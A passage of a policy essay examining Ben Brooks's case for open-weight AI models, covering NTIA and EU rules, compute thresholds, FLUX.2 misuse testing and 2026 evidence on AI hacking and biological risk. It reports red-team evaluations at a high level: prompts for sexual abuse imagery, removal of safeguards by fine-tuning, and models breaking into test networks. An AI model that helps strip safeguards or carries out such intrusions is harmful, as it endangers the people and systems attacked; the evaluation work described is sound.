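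Other rules might burden open developers without mentioning them. Until late in the negotiations, the EU's AI Act would have required testing, record-keeping and registration for every model, including one that a lone researcher had fine-tuned. Broad watermarking rules might bind a researcher who publishes weights but doesn't control the finished product. New liability rules might treat the original developer as if it controlled the people who adapt or deploy its model. Brooks wanted to rely on ordinary product liability instead, taking account of each party's role.

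He was right that rules written for a company that does everything itself fit open models badly. But an open developer lacks control over its users because it chose to publish the model. If it never has to answer for misuse it could have foreseen, it has less reason to test the model properly before release. Ordinary product liability might cover some of these cases, but Brooks did not say which.

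He did support other government action. He repeated his support for laws against the misuse of a person's likeness, and asked that they define the offence precisely and apply regardless of the tool used. He also proposed a government-wide review of gaps in existing laws, agency powers and resources. He asked the new US AI Safety Institute to develop public methods for evaluating models of every type. These would include tests of whether safeguards survive malicious fine-tuning, which would address a serious weakness in his first layer of defence.

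### The four-step test

Brooks suggested that policymakers work through four questions before restricting a model:

1. What is the initial risk of catastrophic misuse, given what the model can realistically do?
2. How far do technical and legal mitigations across the supply chain reduce that risk?
3. Does the remaining risk justify further intervention?
4. What would a restriction cost in transparency, competition and security?

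This is ordinary cost-benefit reasoning, but it is hard to apply when a release can't be undone. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the agency's report on the consultation, warned that evidence of danger may appear only after developers have released a model with the relevant capabilities. By then it is too late to restrict that model. Brooks put the burden of proof on those who wanted restrictions and asked for more than "speculation". Someone more worried about irreversible mistakes would ask the developer to show that release is safe. The test also covers only catastrophic misuse, not the abuse of individuals through fake intimate images.

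In an answer about definitions, Brooks conceded more to his opponents than he did in his main argument. He wrote that when a single theft or misuse could pose an unacceptable risk, as with weapons of mass destruction, regulators might focus on any weights without heightened security, including those of closed models. He meant that closed models can be dangerous too, but his reasoning also implies that nobody should publish a model that poses such a risk, because a developer cannot secure weights it has given to everyone. His disagreement with people like Hogarth was therefore partly about whether such models existed yet.

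### Compute thresholds

Biden's order required reports from developers who trained models with more than 10^26 operations. The EU set a lower threshold, 10^25, above which it presumes a model poses "systemic risk". Brooks called such thresholds "coarse proxies for risk", because they measure the size of a training run rather than what the model can do or what defences exist. NTIA partly agreed. It accepted computation as a rough first filter but wanted other measures too, noting that Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters beat Llama 2 with 70 billion on several benchmarks.

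An open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek later gave Brooks's criticism some support. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a language model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token, or piece of text, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the training took about 3 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the EU's threshold. A rule that applied only above 10^25 or 10^26 operations would therefore not cover DeepSeek-V3, even though the model matched or beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on many benchmarks.

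Brooks had mainly worried that thresholds would lead to unnecessary controls, but in this case they miss a powerful model. That favours rules based on tested capabilities over no rules, and his own test also starts with capabilities. Size is an even poorer guide to image abuse because, as NTIA observed, people can make deepfake videos on a personal computer.

### How far behind are open models?

Brooks advised NTIA to assume that open models would quickly follow closed ones. He wrote that an open model took about 28 months to approach OpenAI's GPT-2, while Llama 2 took about eight months to rival GPT-3.5 and Falcon-180B took about ten months to exceed it. He also wrote that Stable Diffusion approached OpenAI's image model DALL-E 2 within about four months.

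The first figure makes the trend look steeper than it was, because OpenAI published GPT-2's full weights nine months after announcing the model. The GPT-3.5 comparisons also understate how far open models trailed the best closed one. OpenAI had released GPT-4 before Llama 2 or Falcon-180B appeared, and a year later Brooks still named no open model that matched it. Withers (2024) suggested in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* that rising costs and secrecy might lengthen the lag.

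Brooks's forecast has held up better so far. Estimates from 2026 put the lag at about four months, though his figures came from a few pairs of models and are not strictly comparable.

A short lag can support either side. If a foreign developer will soon publish an equivalent model, a national restriction gains little time and mainly hurts domestic developers. Falcon, for example, came from an institute funded by the Abu Dhabi government. But a short lag leaves governments little time to prepare for a dangerous capability before anyone can download a model that has it. NTIA called this interval the "policymaking runway" and recommended testing leading closed models for early warning of what open ones would soon be able to do. If the runway is only four months, testing has to start before or very soon after a closed model's release.

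### What NTIA and the EU decided

NTIA concluded in July 2024 that the evidence did not show either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government collect evidence, set risk thresholds and act if models crossed them. Possible actions included restricting access to weights and requiring licences before release, though the agency said these should require significant evidence of risk. It also wanted criteria for deciding which models needed testing before their weights became public, a position closer to what Brooks had told the Lords than to his March submission.

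Brooks got the immediate outcome he wanted, but it's unclear whether he influenced it. NTIA received 332 comments, held public events, and consulted experts. It also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

The EU gave open developers a firmer concession. Under Article 53 of the AI Act, which has applied since August 2025, developers who release a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence need not prepare the technical documentation that other developers must provide to regulators and to companies building on their models. They must still publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so a developer that passes the 10^25 threshold must normally meet the full obligations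 even if it publishes the weights. Models licensed only for research or non-commercial use do not qualify for the exemption either.

Stability AI had objected to the earlier, broader drafts, but France and Germany, which had votes in the negotiations, had also pressed for lighter rules on model developers.

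## How has he argued for open models since leaving Stability AI?

Since leaving Stability AI in 2024, Brooks has gone from defending the release of open models to arguing that the most capable models should be open too. He still opposes licensing, but he now accepts that governments might require outside testing before release. At Black Forest Labs, he has begun to cite measurements of misuse, which his submissions for Stability AI lacked. Those measurements cover sexual images, but the most serious worries about open models concern hacking and biological weapons.

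### Dependence on Chinese models

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a language model that came close to the best American ones on some tests. Brooks, by then a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, discussed the consequences on a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare (Frazier, Brooks and Patja (2025), in *Ben Brooks on the Rise of Open Source AI*). He said that American security officials had mainly worried about terrorists and other non-state groups misusing open models, but that after R1 they worried about China.

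Brooks feared that China would use free models to make other countries dependent on its industry. DeepSeek's models avoid subjects that Beijing censors, so a search engine built on one might not answer questions about Taiwan or the Uyghurs. He wanted the United States to respond by releasing capable open models of its own. Senator Hawley had instead proposed a bill that, by Brooks's account, would have made it a crime to download a Chinese model, or to upload an open one that people in China could obtain.

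This argument could appeal to legislators who cared more about competing with China than about open research, but it does not fit well with his older claim that open weights free users from their suppliers. A company that has downloaded DeepSeek's weights may not find every flaw in them, but it depends on DeepSeek only for the next version, so it is less dependent than if it rented a closed model.

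Brooks was right that Chinese models would spread. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in November that American companies already use them widely because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best closed models. It found no American open-weight model that could compete on both price and performance, and recommended building one. It also concluded that China had begun to make money from the strategy.

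### Opening the most capable models

OpenAI was planning an open model when Brooks spoke to Lawfare. He welcomed the plan but criticised what he called the "poor cousin theory" of open source, under which companies may publish only models that are small or well behind the best closed ones.

He developed this criticism that August in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), an essay for AI Frontiers. OpenAI had just published gpt-oss, two days before launching its stronger closed model, GPT-5. Meta, until then the best-known American advocate of open models, had suggested it might keep its most advanced future models closed.

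The essay starts from the companies' own forecast that frontier models, the most capable at any given time, will become critical technology. Brooks argues that if they are right and no open model is equally capable, businesses and public agencies will have to rent models from a few firms and won't be able to inspect or adapt them. He calls this "digital feudalism". He also returns to the layered defence he had described to NTIA, adding banks that can block payments, security firms that can fix vulnerabilities, and suppliers that can control the ingredients of dangerous weapons.

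His third premise is that the evidence of catastrophic risk is too uncertain to justify restrictions. He treats risk as a product of the probability of harm, its severity, and our confidence in both estimates. He cited the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review, which found it unclear how AI would affect the balance between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity, or how much it would help someone trying to start a pandemic. He wrote that even the best models offered bad actors "only negligible advantages".

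Counting confidence in this way makes a poorly understood danger look smaller, whereas an insurer would normally charge more for a risk it could not estimate. Brooks says that we would not accept restrictions on speech, groceries, electricity or the web without compelling evidence of harm. But we do make drug companies show that a new medicine is safe before they sell it, so who has to prove what depends largely on the comparison one chooses.

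In the essay, Brooks concedes that, all else being equal, an open model is easier to misuse or modify than its closed equivalent, and that access controls at OpenAI and Anthropic measurably reduce risk. He would restrict technology that is designed for crime or has no other plausible use, such as some piracy software. This exception would almost never cover a general-purpose language model. He would also allow restrictions on a model that poses an "unacceptable" risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. This broader exception might cover a general-purpose model, but he does not say how much risk is unacceptable.

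He also says governments could, "if necessary", require frontier developers to obtain third-party evaluations before release, share the findings with government AI institutes, and document why they chose to go ahead. The developer would still make the final decision, so this would not be a licensing scheme. But the proposal goes further than his 2024 submission to NTIA, in which he asked for better public testing methods without suggesting that developers should have to use them.

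### Laws that burden open models indirectly

Brooks expected that many of the rules that would hurt open developers would come from American states and would not mention open models. In the essay he pointed to efforts in California, New York, Rhode Island, Massachusetts and Vermont to codify or expand developers' liability when someone else misuses or modifies a frontier model. A closed developer can defend itself by showing a court its filters, usage logs and suspended accounts, but an open developer has no such records for a model running on someone else's computer.

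Many of these proposals exempt cheap or small models. Brooks objected that this creates a "regulatory cliff," in which a developer whose open model grows past the threshold suddenly faces liability it cannot estimate and has no clear way to comply.

By 2026 he was more optimistic about California. He told a16z that the state was moving in the right direction, from SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers liable for some harms that other people caused with their models, to SB 53, which focuses on disclosure. He endorsed neither bill. He had the most difficulty with proposals that define an acceptable level of risk, because closed developers can meet such a standard more easily than open ones.

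But his own test requires someone to decide what level of risk is unacceptable. In the Lawfare interview, he had complained that companies were postponing that decision by openly releasing only their weaker models. If legislators don't set a standard, developers will set their own, and courts will review it only after someone has been harmed.

### Testing FLUX.2

At Black Forest Labs, Brooks leads both public policy and "model assurance", which he described in an interview with a16z as validating the company's claims about the risks of its models. He therefore argues for open release and also oversees evidence that it is safe. Andreessen Horowitz, the firm behind a16z, had a stake in Black Forest Labs, which announced in August 2024 that the firm had led its $31 million seed round.

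Black Forest Labs published its main evidence in *Capable, Open, and Safe* in February 2026. It had commissioned an outside firm, Cinder, to test five open-weight versions of its FLUX.2 image model before their release. Cinder also ran the same evaluation on other companies' open models, including some that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance had developed or funded.

Cinder used about 3,800 prompts designed to produce non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) or child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Some were direct requests, others were disguised, and some included photographs for the model to alter. Human reviewers classified the results. For NCII, they considered whether the person shown was undressed and still identifiable. For CSAM, they considered age, nudity and other sexual or abusive features. A "vulnerability" in this evaluation is essentially a prompt that produced a violating image.

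The company's two headline figures measure different things:

- **"Over 10 times fewer"** compares the released FLUX.2 models with other companies' open models. Black Forest Labs reported the rates relative to the worst performer, Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0. Readers can see that FLUX.2 failed far less often, but not how often it failed.
- **"77-98 percent"** compares the released models with earlier versions of themselves, from before the final safety training. If an earlier version had produced 100 violating images, the released one would have produced between 2 and 23. The introduction to the a16z interview quotes only the top of this range, "up to 98%".

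This is much better evidence than Brooks offered at Stability AI. It suggests that safety training makes a large difference to an unaltered model, which should stop some casual abuse. The comparison with rivals is less reassuring, because a determined abuser can download the least safe model on the list instead. Releasing FLUX.2 may therefore add little harm, but its safeguards may not prevent much abuse either.

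The evaluation also did not measure how well the safeguards withstand deliberate modification. Black Forest Labs acknowledged this and said it expected FLUX.2 to be harder to alter than other models. Brooks had asked the US AI Safety Institute to develop such tests in 2024, and he concedes that a skilled person can partly undo trained-in safeguards. The company also found that standard moderation could remove nearly all the remaining violations, but deployers can choose not to use it.

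FLUX.2 is not entirely open either. Its largest open-weight version, with 32 billion parameters, and the two 9-billion-parameter versions have non-commercial licences. Only the two smallest, with 4 billion parameters each, have a standard open-source licence. When the company launched FLUX.2 in November 2025, it offered the "pro" version only as a hosted service. Brooks's employer thus holds back some of its best work, much like the companies he criticised in his essay.

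### The 2026 debate over restrictions

Rombach, the company's chief executive, used the tenfold figure in a speech to G7 leaders in June 2026. He asked governments for safety tools, evaluation standards and targeted laws, and warned that "a climate of fear around open technology" would leave the world reliant on a few firms (Black Forest Labs, *Our co-founder and CEO urges G7 leaders to back open innovation*, 2026).

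The following month, the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, an open-weight language model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. According to the Axios article *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration considered sanctions on Chinese laboratories that it accused of stealing American research through distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

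On 24 July, Black Forest Labs signed an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), along with Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz, Cinder and many other companies. Brooks did not sign by name, but the letter repeats his arguments about cost, competition, privacy and outside scrutiny. It also argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions".

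The letter is less ambitious than Brooks's essay because it does not commit anyone to publishing their best models, so OpenAI and Google could sign it and keep theirs closed.

Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He wrote that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals. He wanted tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

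Amodei and Brooks are therefore closer than the dispute over the letter suggests, since Brooks had already said that outside evaluations might be acceptable. They differ more on what to assume before test results are available. Brooks presumes that a model should be open, while Amodei wants testing to settle whether openness adds risk. Amodei did not say what should happen to a model that fails.

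In October, another Anthropic executive, Guillaume Princen, said that open models carry more risk by definition, which Constantin (2026) treats as a broader claim than Amodei's. Brooks conceded something close to this in 2025, but he added "all else equal" and thought the benefits usually outweighed the risk.

Washington has not imposed a general restriction on open weights. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the White House planned in August to exempt lower-cost open models from its voluntary vetting scheme. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, over distillation. The industry is still lobbying, and on 2 December *Trade group urges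 lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reported an appeal from the Business Software Alliance.

### Hacking and biological weapons

The most serious objection to Brooks's position is that an open language model could help someone break into a network or make a virus. The FLUX.2 results don't address this objection, because a low rate of sexual images from an image model is not evidence about whether a language model could do either.

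The evidence on hacking has changed greatly since his essay. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded 12 times out of 12 at a median cost of $168.

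AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The test had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so it doesn't show that they could defeat a company that was actively defending itself. Both models are closed, so OpenAI can block attackers from using them, which nobody could do for an open-weight model with the same abilities.

Such a model may not be far off. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that these models trailed the frontier by four to seven months on hacking tasks, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Barry's later estimate for the research group Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, falls within that range. If the lag holds, an open-weight model could match GPT-6.2 Astra by about the middle of 2027. AISI cautioned that its estimate does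 not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that closed ones made in 2026.

Open models can already carry out simpler attacks. Before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the model on a smaller, weakly defended network. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it completed the whole 32-step attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. It is now hard to maintain that the best models give hackers only negligible advantages, even if that was true in August 2025.

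Evidence from real attacks is harder to interpret. The ledger *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 177 reported attacks in 2026, up to 17 November, that involved or probably involved AI, compared with 80 in all of 2025. Some of the increase may reflect better reporting. The ledger doesn't show how much open weights contributed, because 170 of its 289 entries since 2023 don't identify a model.

The public evidence on biological weapons is thinner, and the possible harm is greater. Amodei doubts the industry letter's claim that broad access helps defenders at least as much as attackers. He argues that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. According to Constantin, the research group SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, refused none of the group's hacking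 or dual-use biology tasks. This shows that the model's safeguards are weak, but not that its answers would have helped anyone make a weapon.

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that each developer decides for itself whether a release is safe. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models without presenting comparable tests. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel want common standards that become stricter as models become more capable, and they suggest that some weights might eventually be released only to verified users. Brooks's proposal for outside evaluations would address part of their complaint, but a model reserved for verified users would no longer be open in his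 sense.

### What would justify a restriction?

Brooks argues that restricting access to general-purpose technology should be a "last resort". He told Lawfare that he was not an absolutist who wanted to open everything for all time. He wants governments to monitor new risks, regulate deployers and platforms, and carry out the review of existing law he proposed in 2024 before they restrict models. He noted that when the previous British government asked 12 or 13 regulators whether they had the powers and resources to deal with AI, all but one said yes. Their answers are weak evidence that they could deal with capabilities they had not yet encountered.

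His essay sets no numerical threshold, but it implies what evidence should persuade him. Tests would have to show that an open-weight model, with its safeguards removed, gives attackers substantially more help than they can get elsewhere. There would also have to be good reason to think cheaper measures, such as patching software or screening synthetic DNA orders, could not keep up.

For hacking, an open-weight model that broke into Zero Energy would largely meet the first condition, and repeating the test with active defenders would help meet the second. For biology, researchers could compare how well people perform relevant laboratory tasks with and without the model, using harmless substitutes. Governments could begin both kinds of testing on closed models now, before open ones catch up.

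Even then, Brooks could ask whether a restriction would work, since an American law would not stop Moonshot from publishing model weights in China. Amodei accepts that safety testing would have to be global to be effective, and he thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because they would endanger China too.
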